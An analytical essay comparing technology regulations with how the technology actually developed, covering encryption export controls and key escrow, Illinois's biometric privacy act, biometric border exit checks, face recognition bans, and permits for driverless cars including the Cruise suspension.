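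An error by a factor of 25 would have ruined a limit on computer speed, but it changes the required key length by less than five bits. The error was also toward longer keys than necessary, and a few extra bits add very little computation for the user. In 2002 a volunteer project, distributed.net, found a 64-bit key after nearly five years of searching, and a 90-bit key is 67 million times harder to find.

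### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES. The government worried that a mass market for such phones would defeat court-approved wiretaps, and in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, a chip called Clipper with an 80-bit key and a secret cipher from the NSA. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the plan as partly an effort to forestall a mass market for DES phones.

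Clipper relied on key escrow, an earlier name for key recovery. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During each encrypted call, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators with a court order could collect the two halves, decrypt the call's key and listen. In theory, neither agency could use its half without the order.

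Almost everyone who sent the government written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted Clipper anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard, but few people bought phones that used it. Customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to choose a phone whose calls the American government could decrypt. Later that year, Blaze found that users could forge the locked copy of the key, so they could use the chip's strong encryption without investigators being able to listen in.

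The more basic problem with a voluntary system was that criminals could use something else. Officials conceded that strong encryption without spare keys was already available. But they argued that few people used it and that products with key recovery could displace it in later generations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. This was a reasonable hope, since most criminals use ordinary commercial phones. But it depended on everyone else accepting escrow, which the 1996 export rules were meant to encourage by rewarding companies that built it in. The administration dropped the requirement two years later.

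### Did strong encryption blind investigators?

In July 1997 Freeh told a Senate committee that the spread of strong encryption without key recovery would ultimately devastate the ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism. He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. But part of it can be checked, because Congress required prosecutors, starting with the year 2000, to report how often their wiretaps ran into encryption and whether they could read the messages anyway. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the totals every year.

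| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, not readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 22, including 7 from earlier years | 4 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

The feared effect barely showed up in these wiretap figures for more than a decade after the export limits ended. The four cases in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012* were the first in which encryption kept investigators from reading a message. In 2015 such cases still made up only about one wiretap in 400. Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016) said that fewer suspects were using encryption than readers might think.

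Messaging apps soon began encrypting conversations automatically, with keys held only on users' phones, so suspects no longer had to do anything to get strong encryption. By 2020, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, investigators could not read the messages in 383 wiretaps. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* puts the latest number at 486, or 28 percent of all authorized wiretaps. The share is about 35 percent excluding the 329 wiretaps for which prosecutors sent no data.

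"Blind" is still too strong a word. Wiretaps led to 3,743 arrests in 2012 and 5,633 in 2025, even though judges authorized half as many wiretaps in 2025 as in 2012. Arrest totals fluctuate, since a single Florida circuit accounted for 869 of the 2025 arrests, but they do not suggest that wiretapping has stopped working.

Law enforcement officials have a good objection to relying on the low early numbers. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, called them misleading in 2015. *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (The Intercept, 2015) quotes her as saying that agents do not pursue a wiretap at all if they expect the suspect to use an encrypted device. Such cases would not appear in the table. The number of wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, which fits her account. But the decline also fits other explanations, including fewer drug cases, and the courts' figures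 cannot separate them.

Police search seized phones under a different kind of warrant, so the wiretap reports also omit locked phones and understate the problem. The best-known count of locked phones, from the FBI, was several times too high. The FBI said it had failed to get into nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

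Freeh's forecast was therefore wrong about the years when people were using it to make policy, but has since become partly right about wiretaps. Keeping the export limits probably would not have changed this. They never applied to encryption inside the United States, and by June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which offered strong encryption.

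None of these figures is evidence about the NSA's half of the forecast, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Reports* exclude foreign intelligence interceptions.

### Did the controls buy useful years?

The security agencies' best argument is that a limit can be worth having even if everyone knows it will eventually fail. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, seriously considered this argument in a study requested by Congress. Thirteen of the 16 committee members received security clearances so they could examine the secret evidence.

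The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) considered the spread of encryption inevitable and, on balance, good. It recommended relaxing the export controls step by step without abolishing them. Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and officials should raise the limit periodically as technology improved. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust. The report also opposed any domestic ban on encryption, partly because users could easily get around one by encrypting their data before passing it to an approved device.

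The committee's advice to keep raising the limit was sound, but its starting limit of 56 bits was already weak. Blaze and colleagues had called that length increasingly inadequate several months earlier, and EFF broke DES, which uses 56-bit keys, two years later. The committee chose DES partly because customers knew and trusted it, and partly because it thought American spies would be better off with American products using DES than with foreign products using stronger encryption.

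The committee found that the controls had contained exports of encryption hardware reasonably well, though software was much harder to stop. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, wrote that the policy of preventing widespread encryption had succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

They also explain why a delay was valuable to the NSA whatever the key length. Equipment that intercepts messages in bulk has a fraction of a second to determine whether each one is worth recording. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption marks them as interesting, but once even a few percent of the world's traffic is encrypted, however weakly, the equipment has to store too much of it. The NSA was therefore concerned mainly with how many people used encryption at all, and key length was a poor proxy for that. The export rules probably helped the agency more by making encryption slow and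 awkward to sell than by limiting keys to 40 bits.

The value of the extra years is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the costs. The committee members who had seen classified material still favored relaxing the rules, which suggests that the benefit was real but shrinking. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast in 1998 that the existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. Nobody can check that forecast either, because the government abandoned the policy before 2002.

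By 1999 the key-length limit had few defenders left. Online shops needed strong encryption, and so did the military, which wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software. Programmers around the world were giving away open-source software, and if an American program was exported without encryption, a foreign programmer could add it. The government had also been unable to stop people from exporting code in books. When MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP in a typeface designed for scanning, officials did not challenge it. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees when the administration announced in September 1999 that it would do much the same by regulation.

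### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

The weak encryption that companies build to comply with an export limit can remain in software after the limit is repealed. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers settle on an encryption method they both support. In the 1990s the browsers that American companies sold abroad had only weak, export-grade methods, so websites with foreign customers had to accept those methods too. Hardly anyone needed them after 2000, but many engineers left them in for another fifteen years. Deleting them might have cut off a customer with old software, and keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers would choose something stronger.

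Researchers showed in 2015 that limiting the key length of exported encryption was dangerous. Their attacks targeted public keys, which computers use to agree on a secret key at the start of a connection. Mathematical shortcuts make public keys easier to break than secret keys of the same length, so public keys have to be much longer, but the export rules had capped them at 512 bits.

In the first attack, called FREAK, someone between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The website would supply one, and a bug made several major browsers accept it even though they had not asked for it. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing.

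Logjam, published two months later, exploited a weakness in the rules for negotiating a connection, so it did not need a browser bug. Many websites used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. After about a week of preparatory work on that number, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. Of the million most popular websites, about 8 percent of those offering secure connections were vulnerable. Browser makers fixed both problems quickly, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used either attack to steal anything.

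The weakness in GEA-1 was harder to spot. European engineers designed this cipher in 1998 to protect internet traffic on early mobile phones. It had a 64-bit key, but in 2021 a team of German, French and Norwegian cryptographers showed that breaking it took only about as much work as breaking a 40-bit key. They concluded that the weakness was deliberate because the structure behind it was so unlikely to arise by chance. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for the cipher, told reporters that the designers had followed the export regulations of the time, which limited the cipher's strength. The industry's standards had barred GEA-1 from new phones since 2013, but the team still found it in models released in 2018.

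## Did biometrics laws fit the technology that arrived?

The export limits on computers and encryption relied on numerical thresholds that better machines soon made obsolete. Most laws on biometrics (measurements of the body that can identify someone, such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face) contain no such threshold, but their drafters still had to guess who would measure people's bodies and why.

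Illinois legislators expected shoppers to pay with their fingerprints, but the consent law they passed in 2008 came to govern photo tagging and staff time clocks. Congress ordered a biometric check on departing foreigners long before anyone had equipment that worked at a busy airport. From 2019 on, American cities banned their police from using face recognition, partly because it made so many mistakes, and it now makes far fewer.

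### The fingerprint company behind the Illinois law

Pay By Touch let people pay for groceries by pressing a finger to a scanner at the checkout. Investors put $340 million into the company, according to the law firm Drinker Biddle (2019). It went bankrupt and shut down in March 2008, leaving behind a database of about three million customers' fingerprints.

State Representative Kathleen Ryg told her colleagues that a bankruptcy court had approved the sale of a database of customers' fingerprints, and that customers were wondering what would happen to their data. *BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, an attack on the resulting act by the employment law firm Littler, reprints her speech. The legislature passed the bill unanimously and without debate. The harm Ryg feared apparently never happened. *Nervous System*, an account of the episode by the consulting firm BRG, found no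 evidence that anyone had sold the fingerprints or used them again.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) opens with the legislators' reasons for passing it. Large companies were testing "finger-scan technologies at grocery stores, gas stations, and school cafeterias" in the state, and people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The legislators also admitted that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known." An earlier draft lacked this admission and named the company Pay By Touch, so legislators seem to have broadened their reasoning as the bill advanced.

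Under the act, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and get their written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data. Government agencies are exempt. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for actual losses if those are higher. The original text allowed these sums "for each violation" but did not define how to count them.

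The Illinois General Assembly knew it was acting early, but it did almost nothing to ensure it would learn more. The act created a 27-member committee to study biometrics and required it to report before January 1, 2009. All the members had to be in place four months before the final report, which meant by about the start of September 2008, but the act did not take effect until October 3. The section that created the committee expired on January 1, 2009, and the act had no other review clause.

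### From the checkout to the time clock

Paying by fingerprint eventually became common, but in a form the act barely covers. People now approve payments on their own phones with a finger or a face. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a suit over Apple's fingerprint and face recognition features because the data stayed on the customer's device. According to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), the court held that Apple did not possess the data because it did not control it.

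Nobody sued under the act until 2015. One of the first companies sued was Facebook, over Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognized people in uploaded photographs and proposed their names. The act exempts photographs but covers scans of face geometry, which Facebook's software created from users' photographs. In 2021 a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $650 million settlement, after rejecting an earlier proposal of $550 million. The order, *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), put the payment at no less than $345 for each person who filed a claim. About 22 percent of those eligible filed, compared with 4 to 9 percent in a typical consumer case. Facebook also agreed to delete stored face data unless users consented to its keeping them, and to turn face recognition off by default. Its product manager said it would change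 the default worldwide.

About 88 percent of cases under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) are between workers and employers, mostly over fingerprint scanners for clocking in and out, according to *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025), a law review comment on the act's history. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued a theme park that had taken her son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that she did not have to show that anyone had stolen or misused it. This meant that a company that skipped the required paperwork owed damages even if no harm followed. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger), a study for a technology industry group, counts 9 cases filed in 2018, 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020.

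The time clocks exposed a flaw in the damages. A shopper might have paid by fingerprint a few times a week, but some restaurant workers scan theirs dozens of times a day. Since about 2004, the hamburger chain White Castle had required workers to scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs. According to the worker who sued, it did not ask for consent until 2018. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to up to 9,500 workers. The majority said that courts could award less and asked the legislature to clarify its intent.

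In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. White Castle's exposure fell to between $9.5 million (9,500 × $1,000) and $47.5 million (9,500 × $5,000). In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the new limit to cases that were already pending. One plaintiff, Reginald Clay, had scanned his finger about 1,500 times to enter a railroad's facilities. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential damages under the old count at $7.5 million. Under the new limit he can recover at most $5,000 for those scans, unless he proves a larger loss.

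Judges are still deciding how the 2008 wording applies to newer products. The act exempts data taken from "a patient in a health care setting," and companies have argued that this covers software for trying on glasses online. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that the Chicago appeals court revived one suit over such software in 2026 because it wanted more evidence. Another appeals court ruled in 2024 that a "face signature" Meta made from people's photos fell outside the act because the signature could not identify anyone. Ferrero warns that lower courts have since gone further, dismissing suits where the company that collects a scan cannot identify the person scanned, even if some other company could.

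Possession is also in dispute. The Chicago court ruled for Samsung in 2026 because phone users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data. Then on September 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to throw out most of a suit over the face data that Apple's Photos app creates. Apple argued that it can't be responsible for encrypted data it can't read. The judge answered that a company controls the data on its servers if it can lock, move or delete them, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). A jury may still decide that the data aren't scans of face geometry.

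### Was the Illinois act a success?

The judge in the Apple case wrote that Illinois "had the foresight" to protect its citizens. That seems partly right, because legislators tied the duties to a kind of data and didn't mention checkout scanners in the operative text, so the act still applied when the main uses changed. Their central reason, that nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint, applies as much to face data as to the fingerprints Pay By Touch collected.

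The suits have also changed what companies do. Facebook dropped its face recognition system in November 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion people's face data. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of photographs copied off the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people suing Clearview a 23 percent stake in the company. Few people in 2008 expected a business like Clearview, and a law written only for biometric payments would not have covered it.

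Business groups consider the Illinois act mostly wasteful. *Illinois Briefly* (2026), published by the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, calls it a national symbol of litigation abuse that "primarily benefits attorneys." Plaintiffs' lawyers typically take 20 to 40 percent of a settlement. Meta withheld some camera effects from users in Illinois, and other companies chose not to sell certain products there. Employers settled because they could not risk a verdict, and by 2025 only one case had reached trial.

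The critics are right about the damages, but their other objections are less convincing because an employer could comply by having each worker sign a form, and many went a decade without doing it. The damages of $5,000 for every scan were unrelated to any harm, and the legislature took 16 years to correct the amount. A working review clause might have led to a correction much sooner.

The threat of private lawsuits probably mattered more than the accuracy of the forecast. Texas's 2009 biometrics law, which only the state attorney general can enforce, led to far less litigation, though it brought the state a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta in 2024. No one knows how much either law reduced misuse, because little misuse of commercial fingerprint data had been documented in the first place.

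### The border check that Congress ordered early

In 1996 Congress gave the government two years to build a system that would record every foreigner's departure and match it to an arrival, so that officials could tell who had overstayed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress also required the system to use biometrics.

| Year of the law | What Congress wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
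| 1996 | A record of every foreigner's departure by September 1998 | Congress postponed the deadline, and in 2000 it settled for combining existing records by the end of 2005 |
| 2004 | A faster move to biometric records of both arrivals and departures | Officials took fingerprints on arrival, but ended their tests of departure kiosks in 2007 |
| 2007 | Biometric departure checks at airports by mid-2009, with a penalty for lateness | The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline |
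| 2015 | Up to $1 billion from visa fees to pay for the system | Officials began testing face matching in 2016 |

Checking visitors on arrival was easier than checking them on departure, because every arriving visitor already stops in front of an officer. American airports have no passport control for people leaving, and departing international passengers wait in the same halls as domestic ones. The Department of Homeland Security put fingerprint kiosks for departing visitors in 14 airports and seaports, but GAO reported that only about 24 percent of the travelers who were supposed to use them did so. By 2007 the department had devoted about $250 million to departure checks and had no working system.

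Roads were harder still, because drivers leave the country without stopping. Officials told GAO in 2006 that repeating the arrival process for departures at land crossings would cost about $3 billion in new buildings and lanes. They expected that within five to ten years, new technology would identify people as they drove out. That forecast was too optimistic for cars, though it was fairly good for airports.

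Face matching solved the airport problem mainly by making the task smaller. The government already has passport and visa photographs, and airlines send it a list of passengers before each flight. A camera at the gate therefore compares each face with a few hundred photographs instead of millions, and passengers don't have to touch anything. GAO found in 2020 that the system was at 27 airports and met its accuracy requirements. But it was photographing only about 80 percent of passengers, against a goal of 97 percent, largely because airline staff did not always use the cameras.

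In October 2025 the department issued a final rule allowing officers to photograph all departing foreigners at any airport, seaport or land crossing. The rule removed the limit of 15 test sites and the exemptions for children under 14 and people over 79. Officials expected to need another three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports. On that schedule, an order with a two-year deadline will have taken more than thirty years to carry out.

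The mandate doesn't seem to have produced the technology. Face recognition improved because of general advances in machine learning. Congress had threatened carmakers with heavy fines when it demanded cleaner engines, but here it was giving orders to the government's own officials. The penalty in the 2007 law took away a power to admit more countries to visa-free travel, which mostly hurt people other than those officials. The mandate's best feature was probably its vague wording. Congress had asked for biometrics without requiring fingerprints, so officials could switch to face recognition when it became practical.

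Meanwhile the department found cheaper ways to track many departures. It used airline passenger lists to work out who had left by air, and since 2016 it has published estimates of overstays based largely on those lists. Canada shares its own entry records, so an arrival in Canada counts as a departure from the United States. A biometric check also helps detect people leaving on someone else's documents, but that is a smaller benefit than Congress had in mind in 1996.

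Delays also had causes other than missing equipment. The European Union adopted its Entry/Exit System in 2017, when both fingerprint and face matching worked well, and planned to start it in 2020. It postponed the start several times because the central computer system was late and some countries' border posts weren't ready. The system began operating in stages in October 2025, with full operation due in April 2026.

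### Two arguments against face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. The supervisors wrote that the technology would worsen racial injustice and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring." Within months they had to amend the ban because city staff carried iPhones with built-in face recognition.

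Supporters of such bans made two arguments that depend on opposite assumptions about the technology. The first was that face recognition makes too many mistakes, especially with women and people with dark skin. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The second was that a system that works would let the police follow anyone, anywhere. As products improve, the first argument gets weaker because it describes existing products, while the second, which is a forecast, gets stronger.

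Face recognition software did improve. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, tests how often programs fail to find a person whose photograph is in a large database. The best program failed in about 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018, a year before San Francisco's ban. NIST also found in 2019 that many programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or Black people than two white people. But some of the most accurate programs showed little or no difference, so the bias was not inherent in face recognition.

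These results come mostly from clear, front-facing photographs. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had no part in, after software matched a poor image from a shop's security camera to his old driver's license photo. Better software makes such false matches rarer, but the officers also treated a lead as proof, an error that laboratory tests can't measure.

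### Virginia's accuracy requirement

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. The legislature authorized it a year later, on condition that the software had scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in a NIST test and performed about equally well across races, skin tones and sexes. Some proposals for testing AI models would likewise make permission depend on measured performance.

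Virginia's requirement of a 98 percent true positive rate is a weak measure of the danger. It measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Williams's arrest involved a different problem, in which the software proposes the wrong person and the real culprit may not be in the database. Virginia set no numerical limit on those errors. The 98 percent requirement may keep out poor products, but by 2022 it could hardly hold back the leading ones, since the best program had found 99.8 percent of people four years earlier. Requiring similar performance across groups was more useful, though the legislature did not define how similar.

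Virginia's law also bars police from using face recognition to track an identified person through public places in real time, however accurate the software is.

States and cities have since loosened several limits passed in the same period. California banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years and let the ban lapse at the start of 2023. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 amid worry about violent crime. Falling error rates gave lawmakers who had objected mainly to errors less reason to keep the limits. Other factors also contributed to these reversals, and San Francisco has kept its ban on police use.

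### Which justification lasted?

The EU relied more on the surveillance argument. Since February 2025 its AI Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Lawmakers cited biased results as one reason for the restrictions, but they also wrote that live identification may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from attending demonstrations. Greater accuracy would not answer that objection, and the act does not exempt software that passes a test.

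London has no such ban, so police use of live face recognition there offers evidence on whether the two arguments still hold. University of Essex researchers studied police trials that ended in 2019 and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In the year to September 2025, the same police force scanned more than three million faces and reported ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is a reason to keep checking for bias, although ten cases are too few to measure it.

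The complaint that live face recognition does not work is therefore mostly out of date in London, and police now use a working system on huge numbers of passersby, as predicted. Londoners can reasonably disagree about whether 962 arrests justify three million scans, and further gains in accuracy will not settle that disagreement.

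## Did laws for driverless cars fit the cars that arrived?

Legislators in Nevada and California wanted driverless cars, unlike the San Francisco supervisors who banned police face recognition. From 2011 they passed rules to allow the cars, before anyone could buy or hire one. They mostly pictured a car with a licensed person in charge of it. The driverless cars that arrived in large numbers are robotaxis, which a company runs as a fleet, with nobody at the wheel and remote staff to help when a car meets a situation it can't handle.

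Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2, a person drives or supervises constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver within a set area or under set conditions, and a level 5 car would need none anywhere.

Robotaxis are level 4. As of July 2025 nobody had deployed a level 5 car, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

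### What people forecast between 2012 and 2017

| Who and when | Forecast | What was on the road by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | In 2017, volunteers near Phoenix could ride in test cars, usually with a Waymo employee at the wheel |
| Carlos Ghosn, head of Nissan, 2013 | Nissan would have affordable self-driving cars ready by 2020 | Nissan sold none. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area that October |
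| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars would be in use all over the world by 2025 | Robotaxis worked in a limited number of cities, mostly American and Chinese |
| Mark Fields, head of Ford, 2016 | Ford would mass-produce a car for ride-hailing with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford had no such car, and in 2022 it gave up on building one |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Human drivers provided nearly all of them |
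| Philip Hammond, British finance minister, 2017 | Fully driverless cars would be on British roads by 2021 | Britain had only trials |

Most of these people had something to sell or a policy to promote, so they are a poor sample of expert opinion. Legislators still heard their forecasts. Brin made his at the ceremony where California's governor signed the state's driverless car law. Fields and Zimmer were right that ride-hailing would be the main use, but wrong about the date and about whose cars would provide it.

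A vaguer forecast did better. *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (Canis, 2018) mentioned predictions that cars at levels 3 to 5 would be ready for the market within five years. These arguably came true when Honda introduced a level 3 car in 2021. But a level 3 car, unlike a level 5 car, needs a person ready to drive, so legislators couldn't tell from the predictions whether the cars would need a driver, which was what they most needed to know.

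### Who did legislators think would be driving?

Nevada's legislature passed its driverless car bill by 36 votes to 6 in one chamber and 20 to 1 in the other, and the governor signed it in June 2011. Calo thought it was the first law to officially sanction the technology (*Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, 2011). The law ordered the state's motor vehicle department to set safety standards and insurance requirements and to restrict testing to particular areas. It also created a driver's license endorsement for anyone operating an autonomous car. The department wrote the details with help from Google and carmakers. It said the rules covered companies' tests of the cars and what residents would need "to legally operate them in the future" (Lake Tahoe News, 2012).

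For years no carmaker sold residents a car that qualified. The department treated whoever switched the system on as the operator, even if that person was somewhere else, so the driver's seat could be empty. That definition suits an owner who sends a car to collect the children, but it is awkward for a company whose software dispatches hundreds of cars. Nevada later rewrote the statute. The version in Justia's *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2020) lets the department make rules but not add requirements of its own, and it requires a fully autonomous car to be able to bring itself to a safe state if its system fails. The mismatch seems to have done little harm, because Nevada could easily fix it before anyone depended on the old wording.

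The mismatch lasted longer in California. The 2012 law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the rules. Its testing rules of 2014 required a trained employee in the driver's seat, a report on every collision within ten days, and a yearly count of "disengagements," when the system failed or the test driver took over. In December 2015 the DMV proposed requiring cars for public use to have a steering wheel, pedals and a licensed driver. Google, which had designed a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals, objected. In the rules that took effect in April 2018, the DMV dropped the proposal and instead required a communication link to a remote operator. By then Waymo had already run cars with nobody at the wheel in Arizona, which had much lighter rules.

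Germany and Britain legislated later and described robotaxis much better. Germany's 2017 law still required a driver who could take over. Its 2021 law permits level 4 vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor," who can work remotely, can switch the vehicle off or approve a maneuver it proposes. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" on board is not liable for how the car drives itself, and a licensed operator is responsible for the vehicle on journeys without a user-in-charge. The Act also requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

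German and British drafters could look at a working service in Phoenix, which Nevada's drafters could not. Waiting improved the wording, but the better laws did not bring the cars sooner. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) still listed Germany and England among the places where Waymo was only planning to expand. The British government scheduled permits for pilot taxi and bus services for spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027.

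International rules have also moved from supervised to unsupervised cars. A UN regulation of 2020, which the EU applies, covered only level 3 driving in slow motorway traffic, with a driver ready to take over. In 2022 the EU set approval rules for fully driverless vehicles, limited at first to 1,500 of each type a year. In January 2026 a UN working group finished draft rules for automated driving in general, with a vote planned for June and the rules taking effect in 2027 at the earliest.

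### Were driverless cars already legal?

The best argument against the early statutes is that nobody needed them. In *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (2013), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith responded to press claims that driverless cars were illegal in all 50 states by pointing out that an invention is not illegal just because it is new. His law review article of the same title (2014) starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited. Smith looked for a prohibition in the 1949 treaty on road traffic, the federal safety standards and the states' traffic codes. He found rules that might discourage or complicate automated driving, but probably none that banned it.

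Smith also thought special laws could make matters worse. Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat* quotes him saying that rules get more onerous once a specific framework exists, and that such frameworks "are probably looking at the wrong things regardless." Nevada's license endorsement and California's draft steering-wheel requirement both fit that description. Arizona, where the governor relied on a short executive order, got the first public robotaxi service.

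But a company takes a risk if it builds a business on cars that are only "probably legal." Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* reports that Smith himself said their legality depends on how the law is interpreted and enforced. A state that disliked the cars could therefore decide that its existing laws forbade them. California's permits evidently did not keep robotaxis out either. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

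Hubbard could count those rides because California requires permit holders to report them. Such reporting is part of the case for early permits, which give regulators data while fleets are small and let them stop a company without first winning a lawsuit. The quality of the data varied, though. Companies had a lot of discretion over which disengagements to count, and these counts are of little use for cars without a test driver, while ride and crash reports have remained more useful.

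### How well did the permits work when Cruise hit a pedestrian?

California issues permits in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer the cars to the public. A separate commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected that robotaxis were blocking fire crews. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had the company, which had been allowed 300 cars, halve its fleet, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

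On October 2 a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play it all, that a bad internet connection may have interrupted the video, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV received the full recording about ten days after the meeting.

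On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension it stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

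The power to suspend worked well. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash, and much less time after it received the full recording. It could also move Cruise back a stage without restricting Waymo. A state without permits would have found it harder, though not impossible, to single out one company. In 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing by letter after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Uber had moved those tests from San Francisco after refusing to apply for a California permit. A permit might not have saved the pedestrian, since the car already had the backup driver California would have required.

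Reporting worked badly because it relied on the company to describe its own failure. Federal officials later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the project, so the threat of suspension was a much stronger reason to be honest. Cruise had also passed all the stages by August without revealing the problem, because the crash involved an unusual sequence of events that ordinary testing was unlikely to produce.

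### The federal limit on cars without pedals

The federal government regulates how cars are built, and its standards mostly assume a human driver. A manufacturer that wants to leave out a required part, such as a mirror or a brake pedal, can apply for a temporary exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. According to Canis, it would have raised the cap to 25,000 vehicles per manufacturer in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. A Senate bill would have raised the cap to as many as 80,000. Both bills would have stopped states from regulating the design of automated cars.

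The Senate bill never reached the floor. Some senators worried about overriding state laws and about putting so many exempted cars on the road, and the death in Tempe in March 2018 made them more cautious. Members of Congress have since reintroduced versions of the bill. The latest passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, one of its two main sponsors, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

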